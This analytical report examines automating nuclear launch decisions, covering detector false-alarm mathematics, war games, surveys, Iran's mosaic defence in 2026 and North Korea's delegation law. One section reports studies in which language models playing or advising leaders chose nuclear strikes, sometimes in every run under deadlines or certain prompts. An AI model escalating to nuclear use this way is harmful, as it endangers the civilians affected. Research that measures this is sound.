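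Training a model has advantages for narrower tasks, because the model can combine faint clues that nobody could turn into a rule. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile. Similar tools could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or spot a faulty sensor.

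There are many past launches to learn from, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so a model meant to recognise one would have to learn from simulations, as Horowitz told Field. Singer makes the same point about data on fighting a nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin saw part of this difficulty, noting that a computer had mastered the board game Go by playing it over and over, which is impossible with nuclear war. A simulator can generate millions of imaginary attacks, but they will resemble what its designers expect, and an enemy planning a surprise would try to do something else.

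Testing has the same problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector catches at least 99 percent of attacks, testers would need to run it on about 300 real attacks without a single miss. High overall accuracy would not show that the detector catches attacks, because almost all the test cases would be harmless. If only one suspicious event in 10,000 is an attack, a program that always outputs "no attack" is right 99.99 percent of the time but misses every attack.

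O'Brien expects enemies to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis and to destroy sensors and communications once fighting begins. In Go, by contrast, both players can always see where every piece is. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a hostile state or group might hack an automated system to start a war between its enemies.

Some of the criticism from 2019 is out of date. O'Brien pointed out that automated systems struggled even with clear data, but current models handle ambiguous material far better. They could easily reproduce Petrov's reasoning about a handful of missiles, which many books and articles describe. But they still have no real attacks to learn from and depend on sensors for information.

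### Why most alarms would be false

If attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For illustration, if one suspicious event in 10,000 is a real attack, a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of other cases would raise about ten false alarms for every real attack it catches.

Out of a million events, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 events produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms are therefore real, or about 9 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

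*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Better detectors help, but independent evidence helps much more:

| Evidence of an attack | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% |
| One alarm from a detector with a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| Alarms from two equally good detectors that share half their false alarms | 16% |
| Alarms from two equally good detectors with independent errors | 99% |
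| One alarm, then confirmed nuclear explosions | 99.99% |

In the last row, sensors are assumed to confirm explosions in 99 percent of real attacks and to report them falsely after one false alarm in 100,000. Explosions are strong evidence because little else looks like them and because the sensors that detect them need not share a fault with the satellites. The Soviet procedure required this kind of evidence before retaliation, and the 2019 proposal dropped that requirement to save time. Waiting for explosions is disastrous if the attack is real, but it prevents a war if the alarm is false.

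The United States already checks satellite warnings against ground radars. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also use two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. The second system would help only if its errors differed from the first's, and two models trained on simulations might both fail on the same unfamiliar attack. Forged data can also make both fail, because an enemy who knows about both systems will try to deceive both.

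The result also depends heavily on *p*, which sensors cannot measure. If one suspicious event in 100 is an attack, perhaps because a war has begun, the chance that a single alarm is real rises from 9 to 91 percent. When Petrov judged that a surprise attack was unlikely, he was in effect estimating *p*. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether it is a threat, which requires understanding the political and military situation. A programmed response would need to include an estimate of *p*, which a president working through scenarios in peacetime could only guess.

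### Which automation helps

Depp and Scharre would accept some uses of AI in nuclear systems. They think it can make war less likely if it improves early warning or helps forces survive a first strike, because leaders then have less reason to fear a surprise attack. In the example above, a tenfold cut in false alarms would be a large improvement even though half the remaining alarms would still be false. They see dead hands as destabilising, because an accident could more easily lead to war. They want the United States to reject such systems explicitly and strengthen its ability to retaliate instead.

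They also oppose putting nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Launching a missile is a decision to attack, but a government might send out an armed drone only as a warning and then lose contact with it. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost their link to it.

Even helpful automation can influence a decision by how it presents information. Depp and Scharre imagine an AI system trained to detect the fuelling of a missile. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" is already an interpretation and may be wrong. They also ask whether an officer could simply pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or would have to examine the data and form a judgement. A human would be involved either way, but an officer who only passed on the recommendation would add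 almost no protection against a false alarm.

The United States has not adopted Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers said in 2025 that AI could speed up decisions and help orders get through, but that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp found in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, including on the cybersecurity of the command network, but the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence and office work.

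## 2018 to 2026: experiments on handing launch decisions to machines

No state is known to have let a machine decide on a launch, so researchers have studied the question indirectly. Some have run war games in which players had to protect a threatened nuclear command. Others have asked British politicians how they would respond if Russia put a computer in charge of its weapons. Still others have had language models play the leaders in imaginary nuclear crises.

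### Teams that feared for their command

In 2018 Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, devised a game about cyberattacks on nuclear command. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results from 580 players in 115 teams.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength had stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the region. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The team wrote a plan for each scenario, partly by choosing from a list of 16 possible actions.

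The organisers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams learned that the enemy had found a way into their nuclear command network and could probably stop them from launching for an unknown length of time. Others learned that they could do this to the enemy, that both sides could do it, or that neither could. Such an attack resembles a decapitation strike, except that the leaders are alive when they lose contact with their forces.

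| Whose nuclear command was open to attack | Teams that went on nuclear alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only the enemy's | 41% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 11% |
| Only the team's own | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had their own cyber weapon. A weakness in their own command made many players more cautious. In the first scenario, 60 percent of those with the weakness but no cyber weapon said the weakness had held them back from nuclear use, often because they doubted their weapons would work.

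Many teams that knew of a weakness in their command nevertheless gave lower commanders authority to launch the weapons or automated the launch. Schneider and colleagues do not report how many did so, although they give figures for alerts, attacks and several other actions. If the organisers divided the teams evenly, fewer than 60 knew of a weakness, so "many" probably means some share of that number.

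The best-known account of the games makes automation sound more popular. In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a 2023 Atlantic article, Andersen wrote that players had tried with "surprising regularity" to fully automate their nuclear forces. He was summarizing what Schneider told him, and he gives no number either. He describes the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. At least one former head of state took part, but 18 percent of the players were students or early in their careers, and only 16 percent claimed nuclear expertise.

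The plans that Schneider and colleagues quote are also ambiguous about whether people or machines would make the launch decision. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its forces, and another wanted to bring its command "to an autonomous level". A third would have announced that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate. But submarines have crews, so giving them that authority is pre-delegation, and "autonomous" may mean only that a unit can act without its headquarters. Some of the apparent support for automation may therefore have been support for pre-delegation to people.

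Some of these orders were dangerous whether a person or a machine carried them out. One team authorised lower commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, whereas the Soviet reserve post needed both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact. Under this order, a hacker could have started a nuclear war, and perhaps so could an ordinary fault that looked like hacking. The team that gave authority to every site would have retaliated if it was losing the war, even without a nuclear attack. This threat was meant to prevent a conventional defeat and had little to do with decapitation.

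No opponent responded to the teams' plans, so players could not see where their orders would lead, and no team saw its machine fire by mistake. Players rarely explained how the machine would work, and Andersen asks whether anyone could have put one in place before the crisis ended. Players also assumed that technology would work in their favour. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Some teams planned to repair the weakness in their network, although the organisers had told them that nobody knew how.

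Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the threat worse than it would probably be. They think such an attack is unlikely to be possible unless a state has built a highly centralised network with few backups. They propose spreading command over more sites, with more links between them, to protect the leaders' orders without handing the decision to anyone else. However, Schneider (2026) warns that complex networks raise the risk of accidental nuclear use.

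The players had good reason to fear for their command, because most teams that could attack the enemy's command did so. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams used the cyber weapon when their own command was safe, and 92 percent used it when their command was not. Many players thought a cyberattack would escalate the war less than other kinds of attack. They seem to have overlooked how an enemy might react to losing contact with its nuclear forces, even though some teams had responded to the same problem by giving up control of their own forces.

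### An automated threat over Estonia

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested how people respond when an enemy automates its weapons. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch as soon as Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

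Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

| Survey | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO attacked | Willingness to back down | Expectation of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
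| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points higher | No clear difference |

In an August 2026 magazine article about the study, Schwartz and Horowitz put the rise in the public's belief at over 13 points. They mention over 1,000 citizens, so the figure may come from the second survey.

The effects were modest. In the first survey, 20 percent of citizens strongly opposed defying Putin when a computer was in charge, compared with 10.9 percent when he was. Even so, 42 to 47 percent supported using missiles and aircraft against the invasion. The statement that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision may have increased the effect. The second survey left this out, and the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

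The results for members of parliament are harder to explain. The members put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 percent in both versions, yet were less willing to fight when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimate, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down. The difference could also be partly chance, because nine points in a group of 117 is only about ten people.

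This experiment is about coercion, the use of threats to get one's way, and offers little evidence about retaliation after a decapitation strike. In the Estonian scenario Putin is alive and able to give orders, and the machine would use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack. NATO may doubt his threat to strike Britain because doing so could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. A computer could make the threat more believable because it would not hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws away the steering wheel to force the other to swerve.

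A state planning a decapitation strike has a different reason to doubt retaliation. It would probably expect the survivors to want to retaliate, but might hope that nobody was left with the authority and means to order it. An officer in a bunker could remove that hope just as well as a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz compared the machine only with Putin, so their results can't show whether it would deter a decapitation strike better than an officer would. They leave the use of automation against such strikes to future research.

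The respondents also had no reason to doubt that the machine existed and was switched on. In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a real government would struggle to prove this, because it would not want to show its enemies the software. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim could bring some of the benefit without the risk of an accident. They think an autocratic government known to distrust its own military would be more believable. Even a doubtful claim might have some effect, because the target could not be sure it was false.

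### Language models in nuclear crises

Defence ministries are exploring AI for analysis and advice, so researchers have begun to test how language models handle nuclear crises. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce written answers. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put the models of that time in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

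In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly.

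The rules strongly influenced these results. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. A nuclear strike could win the game, so a model about to run out of time could gain from launching. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

He also had the software occasionally replace a player's action with a more extreme one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. Two of the three moves to all-out war happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a larger but still limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

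Players averaged about 31 moves per game, and 86 percent of the games had at least one accident. This suggests that perhaps one move in fifteen went wrong. The rate doesn't measure how often real forces make mistakes, but it shows how a small risk on each decision can become a large one over a long crisis.

#### One decision instead of a long crisis

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision. The models advised an invented country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. The instructions stated that the leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the choice as a move in a board game.

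The models differed widely. In the English-language runs, GPT-5.2 launched all 30 times even when its side was certain to win without a strike. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but launched in 90 percent of runs when its side would otherwise lose.

Seemingly minor instructions greatly changed how some models behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when its side was already winning. With an added instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese, and the rest of the prompt still in English, it was 37 percent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which emphasizes the victims, may explain the effect, but he could not examine the models' training data.

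*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The test, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI, included 76 crises. In each, a model advised a real nuclear state and chose one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each of the eight models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers and threatened it in 8 to 22 percent.

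On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, but in only about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because states have different nuclear policies and some threaten early use. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no clear difference for the other five models.

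GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so it shows how much the result depends on the test:

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader in a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader with limited time to win | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser told to win against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 100% of runs |
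| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real nuclear state | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's percentages should be higher than those of Jensen and colleagues because a game contains many decisions. But a 2 percent chance on each of 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with a deadline, adds up to only about 20 percent, so most of the gap must come from the situation and the instructions.

#### A model as fallback commander

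In these studies, the models advised or replaced living leaders and chose whether to escalate or strike first, so the results do not show how a model would perform as a fallback commander. A fallback commander would have to work out whether the leaders were dead, whether nuclear weapons had exploded, and whether its instructions called for retaliation. A low rate of nuclear use would not prove that a model was suitable, because under the always/never dilemma it must also fire when a valid order requires it. A proper test would mix real attacks with false alarms and count both failures to launch and mistaken launches.

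The models' inconsistency still matters for that job. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and on average a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24 percent of the crisis questions. Engineers could make a model give the same answer each time by removing the randomness, but that answer might be a bad one. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also used nuclear weapons most often.

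A government could also train a model for the task and give it detailed instructions, and that model might behave quite differently. Jensen and colleagues say that anyone using a model with its own instructions, documents and tools should test the complete system. They also warn that their results apply only to the versions they tested.

### From players to real leaders

A government would need years to build and test an automatic launch system, and someone would then have to switch it on. A team in Schneider's game could do all of this by writing one sentence in its plan. Soviet leaders had a design for such a system and turned it down. The games are reasonable evidence that people under pressure find the idea attractive, but much weaker evidence that a government would pay for such a system and use it.

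Real leaders also have more to lose by giving up control. Players held office for only about three hours, while political leaders, Schwartz and Horowitz note, are often reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions. Players also had to persuade their teams, and one reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. Nobody could overrule an American president in this way, so a real decision might depend much more on one person's judgement than decisions in the game did.

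The members of parliament were real politicians, but they answered as the target of a threat and were not asked whether Britain should automate its own weapons. In a real crisis the prime minister would make the nuclear decision, so the members' answers are more useful for judging how much support a prime minister might have for standing up to Russia.

The studies of language models show a risk for a leader who asks a model for advice, though the studies are not evidence about how leaders think. In a crisis, the leader might ask only once and could not tell from the answer that asking again could have produced the opposite advice.

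None of these experiments measures how well a fallback deters a decapitation strike. Schneider's game could be adapted to do so, because most of its teams were willing to attack the enemy's command. Researchers could tell some teams that an officer would retaliate if the enemy's leaders lost contact, tell others that a machine would, and tell the rest nothing. If the first two groups attacked equally rarely, the machine would provide no more deterrence than the officer to justify its extra risks.

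## 2026: leadership strikes on Iran and North Korea's published delegation

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war on Iran with a strike on its leaders. Israeli jets bombed the leadership compound in Tehran and killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989 and had the final word on war and peace. Iran also lost the chief of its general staff, its defence minister, the secretary of its Defence Council and General Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (Vatanka 2026, *After Khamenei*). The Corps is separate from the regular army and controls most of Iran's missiles.

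Iran had a lawful commander-in-chief again within hours. Its constitution passes a dead leader's powers, including command of the armed forces, to a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March. Israel had tried to disrupt the succession by bombing the headquarters of the clerical assembly that chooses the leader, but the members were meeting online.

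The leaders could have met in the tunnels and bunkers under the compound. Giustozzi writes in *Managing chaos* (2026) that Khamenei lived mostly underground by then, but did not want senior colleagues to suffer the indignity of being led there.

### How Israel found the leaders

American and Israeli officers divided up the targets before the war, and Israel took responsibility for killing leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* describes Israel's methods, based on interviews with unnamed security officials. Israel had recruited informers inside the Iranian government and hacked street cameras, payment systems and the hubs that carry the country's internet traffic. A new, classified AI platform searched this material for clues to how leaders lived and moved. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli researcher who once served in the army's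 cyber-intelligence unit, said much of the data had long been available but nobody had been able to process it.

It is unclear how much the platform contributed to the strike on Khamenei. Israeli intelligence had been monitoring his meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year, and learned at the last minute that one planned for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning. Giustozzi credits highly placed spies, whose tips could be understood without AI. The platform may have mattered more in the following weeks, when Israel was hunting many less prominent people. By late March the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior officials killed. The officials who described the platform presented it as a tool for finding people and did not suggest that it decided whom to attack.

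Some of Iran's own precautions helped its enemies. Israeli hackers got into databases that the security forces kept of the sites where leaders would gather in an emergency. Iran had also routed its internet traffic through a few central hubs so that it could cut off the public's access, and an intruder at those hubs could see messages sent by officials, their guards and their relatives.

### Mosaic defence

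The Guards had been preparing to fight without orders from Tehran for two decades. In 2005 they announced a doctrine called mosaic defence, developed under General Mohammad Jafari, who became their commander two years later. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) traces the doctrine to Iranian studies of American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, where strikes on highly centralised governments had quickly turned the war in America's favour.

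The doctrine divides the Guards into 31 commands, one for each province. Each has its own headquarters, intelligence and stock of weapons, and can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* quotes Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist, as saying that provincial commanders have the power to make decisions and can keep fighting as a cohesive force when they lose contact with Tehran. They work from general instructions issued beforehand. Searle (2026) adds in *Operation Epic Fury/Roaring Lion is an IW Showcase* that each leader has three or four successors named in advance.

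This is pre-delegation for conventional weapons. The instructions are secret, so outsiders do not know which targets they allow, what must happen before a commander may fire, or when his authority ends. Under the American instructions of 1959, a commander's authority ended once he could reach the president or a successor.

Mosaic defence was also designed mainly to let each province resist an invading army, not to fire missiles at other countries. Accounts differ on who could order such launches. Searle writes that the provinces had authority to launch missiles at neighbouring countries. Giustozzi, citing sources inside the Guards, writes that authority was divided by branch, and that the aerospace, naval and ground forces each ran themselves and passed authority further down. If he is right, "mosaic defence" only loosely describes how Iran's missile forces worked in 2026.

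The doctrine had helped Iran little a year earlier. In June 2025 Israel killed many Iranian commanders at the start of a 12-day war, and Iran's missile attacks became less coordinated as the war went on. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, think the loss of commanders, launchers and radars contributed to this. They argue that Iran fully implemented the doctrine only in 2026, after the American military build-up had given it time to prepare.

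### The strikes on Oman

On 1 March drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman and injured a foreign worker. Oman was an awkward target because it had been hosting talks between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera the same day that the attack was "not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as saying that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions "given to them in advance".

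Read literally, this describes a known danger of pre-delegation, in which an officer carries out an order written before the war and nobody who knows how things have changed can reach him. The choice of target is consistent with that reading. The United States has had access to Duqm since 2019, so a list of American facilities drawn up in peacetime could well have included it.

Araghchi's account has weaknesses. He also said that Iran had already told its forces to be careful about their targets, so at least some orders were getting out. The attacks also continued. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute critical of Iran, lists several more on Duqm and the port of Salalah on 2 and 3 March, a later one that hit Salalah's fuel tanks, and one on 13 March that killed two people in the city of Sohar. Tehran's explanation changed too. After a strike on 11 March, it denied any involvement and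 promised an investigation, according to AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf states. The Stimson Center reports that Tehran blamed Israel for attacks on Salalah and Sohar.

Some analysts therefore regard the talk of isolated units as a convenient denial. Ahram Online's *Why Iran struck Oman* argues that repeated strikes across the Gulf made the excuse of a mistake implausible. JISS, an Israeli institute, argues more broadly that Tehran has used deniability as a policy tool for decades. It was writing about a later case, in which Iran reportedly blamed "rogue elements" for attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Deniability would be especially useful against Oman, since Iran could put pressure on the Gulf while keeping a friendly government as a go-between.

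Giustozzi provides evidence that somebody was still directing the war. His sources said that Iran originally planned a massive missile attack on Israel but changed the plan twice within days. It began with limited strikes, apparently as a warning, and spread the war across the region once Khamenei's death was confirmed. Units that only followed old instructions could not have changed course together.

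A third explanation is that the units had a commander, but he did not answer to Araghchi. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) says that Ahmad Vahidi had in practice led the Guards since Pakpour's death. It also cites a report in anti-government media that President Masoud Pezeshkian had accused Vahidi and another general of escalating the strikes on Gulf states "unilaterally". Pezeshkian had publicly apologised to Arab states for the attacks.

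Isolation could explain the first strike on Duqm, but two weeks of attacks on Omani ports look more like a decision by the Guards' leaders, or at least a failure to forbid them. Araghchi may have been telling the truth when he implied that he could not control the units, since a foreign minister does not command troops. If so, the attacks on Oman would be a case of generals overruling politicians, which can happen even when communications work perfectly. The available evidence does not rule out any of the three explanations, and different strikes may have had different causes.

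### Whether the units stopped when told

The April ceasefire was a clearer test, because Iran's leaders had publicly agreed to stop firing. Washington and Tehran accepted a two-week truce on the evening of 7 April, American time. In *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026) counted 155 missiles and drones that Iran fired at Israel and the Gulf states on 8 April, after the truce had begun, and 14 on 9 April, all drones aimed at Bahrain and Kuwait.

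Over the whole war they counted about 7,400 missiles and drones, or roughly 180 a day, so fire on the first day of the truce was not far below the wartime average, though that average includes the heavier attacks of the early weeks. Fire then fell by more than 90 percent in a day.

Tehran had warned that the ceasefire order would take time to reach its units, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). Many units were fighting under decentralised command, air strikes had damaged communications with them, and the internet was down. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, advised Iran to send a "carrier pigeon" to its remote units with the order. No public account explains how the order reached the units, or which received it last.

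The strikes on Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates may have been deliberate rather than the result of late orders. Somebody attacked an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan Island on the morning of 8 April, and Iran's state broadcaster described the strikes as a response. ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) accepts that explanation. If that is correct, the forces were obeying a new order. The Guards then contradicted the broadcaster. Bernama's *Iran Denies Launching Missiles at Gulf States After Ceasefire* (2026) quotes their statement that Iranian forces had launched nothing at any country since the truce began.

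Cicurel and colleagues think both causes were at work, because Tehran may have been unable to stop every launch at once and also had a reason to let some continue, as pressure before the talks. The timing supports this view. Turani (2026) notes in *Tehran factions jostle for credit as fragile ceasefire unfolds* that Israel and Jordan reported intercepting missiles within minutes of Iran's announcement. That was too soon for the missiles to be a reply to the truce, and perhaps too soon for an order to arrive. The drones that reached Kuwait later that day are easier to explain as retaliation for Lavan.

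The June 2025 war offers a rough comparison. By Carvalho and Rego's account, Iran launched its last wave of attacks minutes before the fighting ended, although Israel accused it of a small violation afterwards. In 2026, with authority spread more widely, Iranian fire took about two days to die down. Delegation may have caused the delay, but the 2026 war also lasted three times as long and did more damage to Iran's communications.

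Iran did stop firing, even though it still had weapons. The day before the truce, The Soufan Center's *Iran's Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) reported an American intelligence assessment that the arsenal was only partly depleted. Iran did not fire missiles at Israel again until 7 June, and according to PBS News' *Israel says Iran launched missiles in first bombardment since fragile ceasefire* (2026), that attack followed an Israeli strike on Beirut. Two months without a missile attack on Israel would be hard to explain if provincial commanders had been free to fire as they liked. No public evidence shows that any unit received the order to stop and refused it.

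This is the best recent evidence on whether a state can recall force it has delegated, and it is fairly encouraging for conventional weapons. But conditions were favourable, because Iran had a new supreme leader and new generals who had been in place for a month and wanted the truce. If the strikes had left nobody able to order a halt, the units would have had only their existing instructions for deciding when to stop. A delay of a day or two would also be intolerable with nuclear weapons, since a single late launch could restart the war on a far larger scale.

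### How well the scattered forces fought

Delegation allowed Iran to keep firing but probably made its fire less effective. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that dispersed units are harder to destroy but "won't achieve critical mass". Any air defence that can engage only a limited number of targets at once is easier to overwhelm with one large salvo than with several small ones. For example, a hypothetical battery that can stop 20 missiles at once would let through 40 from a single salvo of 60, but none from twelve separate salvos of five. Scattered commanders without good communications cannot time their launches together.

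By 9 March, ten days into the war, strikes on missiles and launchers had already limited Iran's retaliation, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 9, 2026* (2026). According to the institute's August report, the killing of commanders had probably also made it harder for Iranian forces to coordinate. Losing launchers and losing commanders would both make salvos smaller, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decline.

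Iran turned increasingly to small drones, which a few people can launch without much coordination. Searle notes that its attacks killed more people in the Gulf states than in Israel. They also cut Saudi oil production capacity by about 600,000 barrels a day. But he considers the closure of the Strait of Hormuz Iran's most effective operation. About 140 ships a day had used the strait before the war, and only nine passed in the first day and a half of the truce. Giustozzi says the leadership in Tehran decided on the closure, so it may have owed little to provincial autonomy.

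The line of succession may also explain resilience that has been credited to mosaic defence. Giustozzi's sources said Pakpour's death had little effect on the Guards and hinted at a hidden command structure prepared for such a case. With replacements ready at each level and a council in charge within hours, Iran might have kept fighting even without independent provincial commands. Four weeks into the war, Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran's government was battered but stable. The newspaper reported that more militant subordinates had often replaced the men Israel killed.

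The doctrine failed as a deterrent. Iran had publicised it for about twenty years, but its enemies still struck the leadership in 2025 and again in 2026. They may have concluded from the first war that the doctrine did not work, or believed in it and judged the retaliation bearable. In the model given earlier, *r* is the share of the risk that a known fallback removes. Iran's experience suggests that *r* can be close to zero if the fallback threatens only conventional attacks. A nuclear fallback threatens far worse retaliation, so *r* would not necessarily be as low.

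### North Korea writes delegation into its constitution

North Korea has published a nuclear threat. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, has good reason to fear a decapitation strike, since South Korea has openly planned to attack the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year.

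In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces. Article 3 gives Kim sole command. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the forces must launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

On 5 May 2026 the South Korean government released the text of a revised North Korean constitution, which the North's parliament had approved in March. Article 89 confirms Kim's command over the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate it to the Nuclear Forces Command, a body under the State Affairs Commission, which Kim chairs.

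| Text | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces law of 2022, Article 3 | An enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system | The forces must strike at once, following a plan made in advance |
| Constitution released in 2026, Article 89 | Kim chooses to delegate | The Nuclear Forces Command receives authority to use the weapons |

The provision for an automatic strike was more than three years old when some press reports conflated it with the delegation clause and presented it as a new response to Khamenei's death. The delegation clause does appear to be new to the constitution, as Kim, Park and Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification*, but it may not reflect a new policy. *Quick Take*, from the North Korea website 38 North, says it is highly probable that the clause only makes public, in broad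 terms, the country's existing plans for a war or a strike on its leaders. It says such delegation has most likely been "on the books for years".

The link to Iran is also doubtful because the clause on delegation may have been written before the war. 38 North believes the published text combines amendments from several sessions of parliament between 2021 and 2026. Parliament's March session came after Khamenei's death, so the strike could have influenced the clause's wording or the decision to include it, but no document shows that it did.

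### What "automatic" means in the North Korean law

Article 3 doesn't mention sensors, computers or any device that would launch missiles by itself. It sets out what the armed forces must do in a given situation. Someone has to judge that the command system is in danger, find the plan and pass on the order, and crews have to carry it out. Han notes that North Korean exercises have rehearsed the authentication of orders, which is a task for people. A closed state could hide such a device, so the absence of evidence is weaker proof there than it would be elsewhere. But the word "automatically" doesn't imply that one exists. An archivist also called the American plan of the 1960s automatic, and that plan relied on officers throughout.

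Even as an order to people, Article 3 can be dangerous, because its condition is much looser than those of the American and Soviet arrangements, which required signs of nuclear explosions. It does not require that Kim be dead, that his officers have lost contact with him, or that the enemy has used nuclear weapons. A conventional attack like the one on Tehran would satisfy it, presumably by design. So might a raid on a communications site, or a cyberattack that officers mistook for the start of a larger attack.

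Article 89 says only that Kim "may" delegate, so it gives the Nuclear Forces Command no authority until he does, and a surprise attack could kill him first. The Soviet reserve command post had the same weakness. Article 3 avoids this problem on paper because its order is already in force. Outsiders do not know whether Kim has ever delegated his authority, whether lower commanders can arm the warheads without him, or whether they would start a nuclear war for a leader who was already dead.

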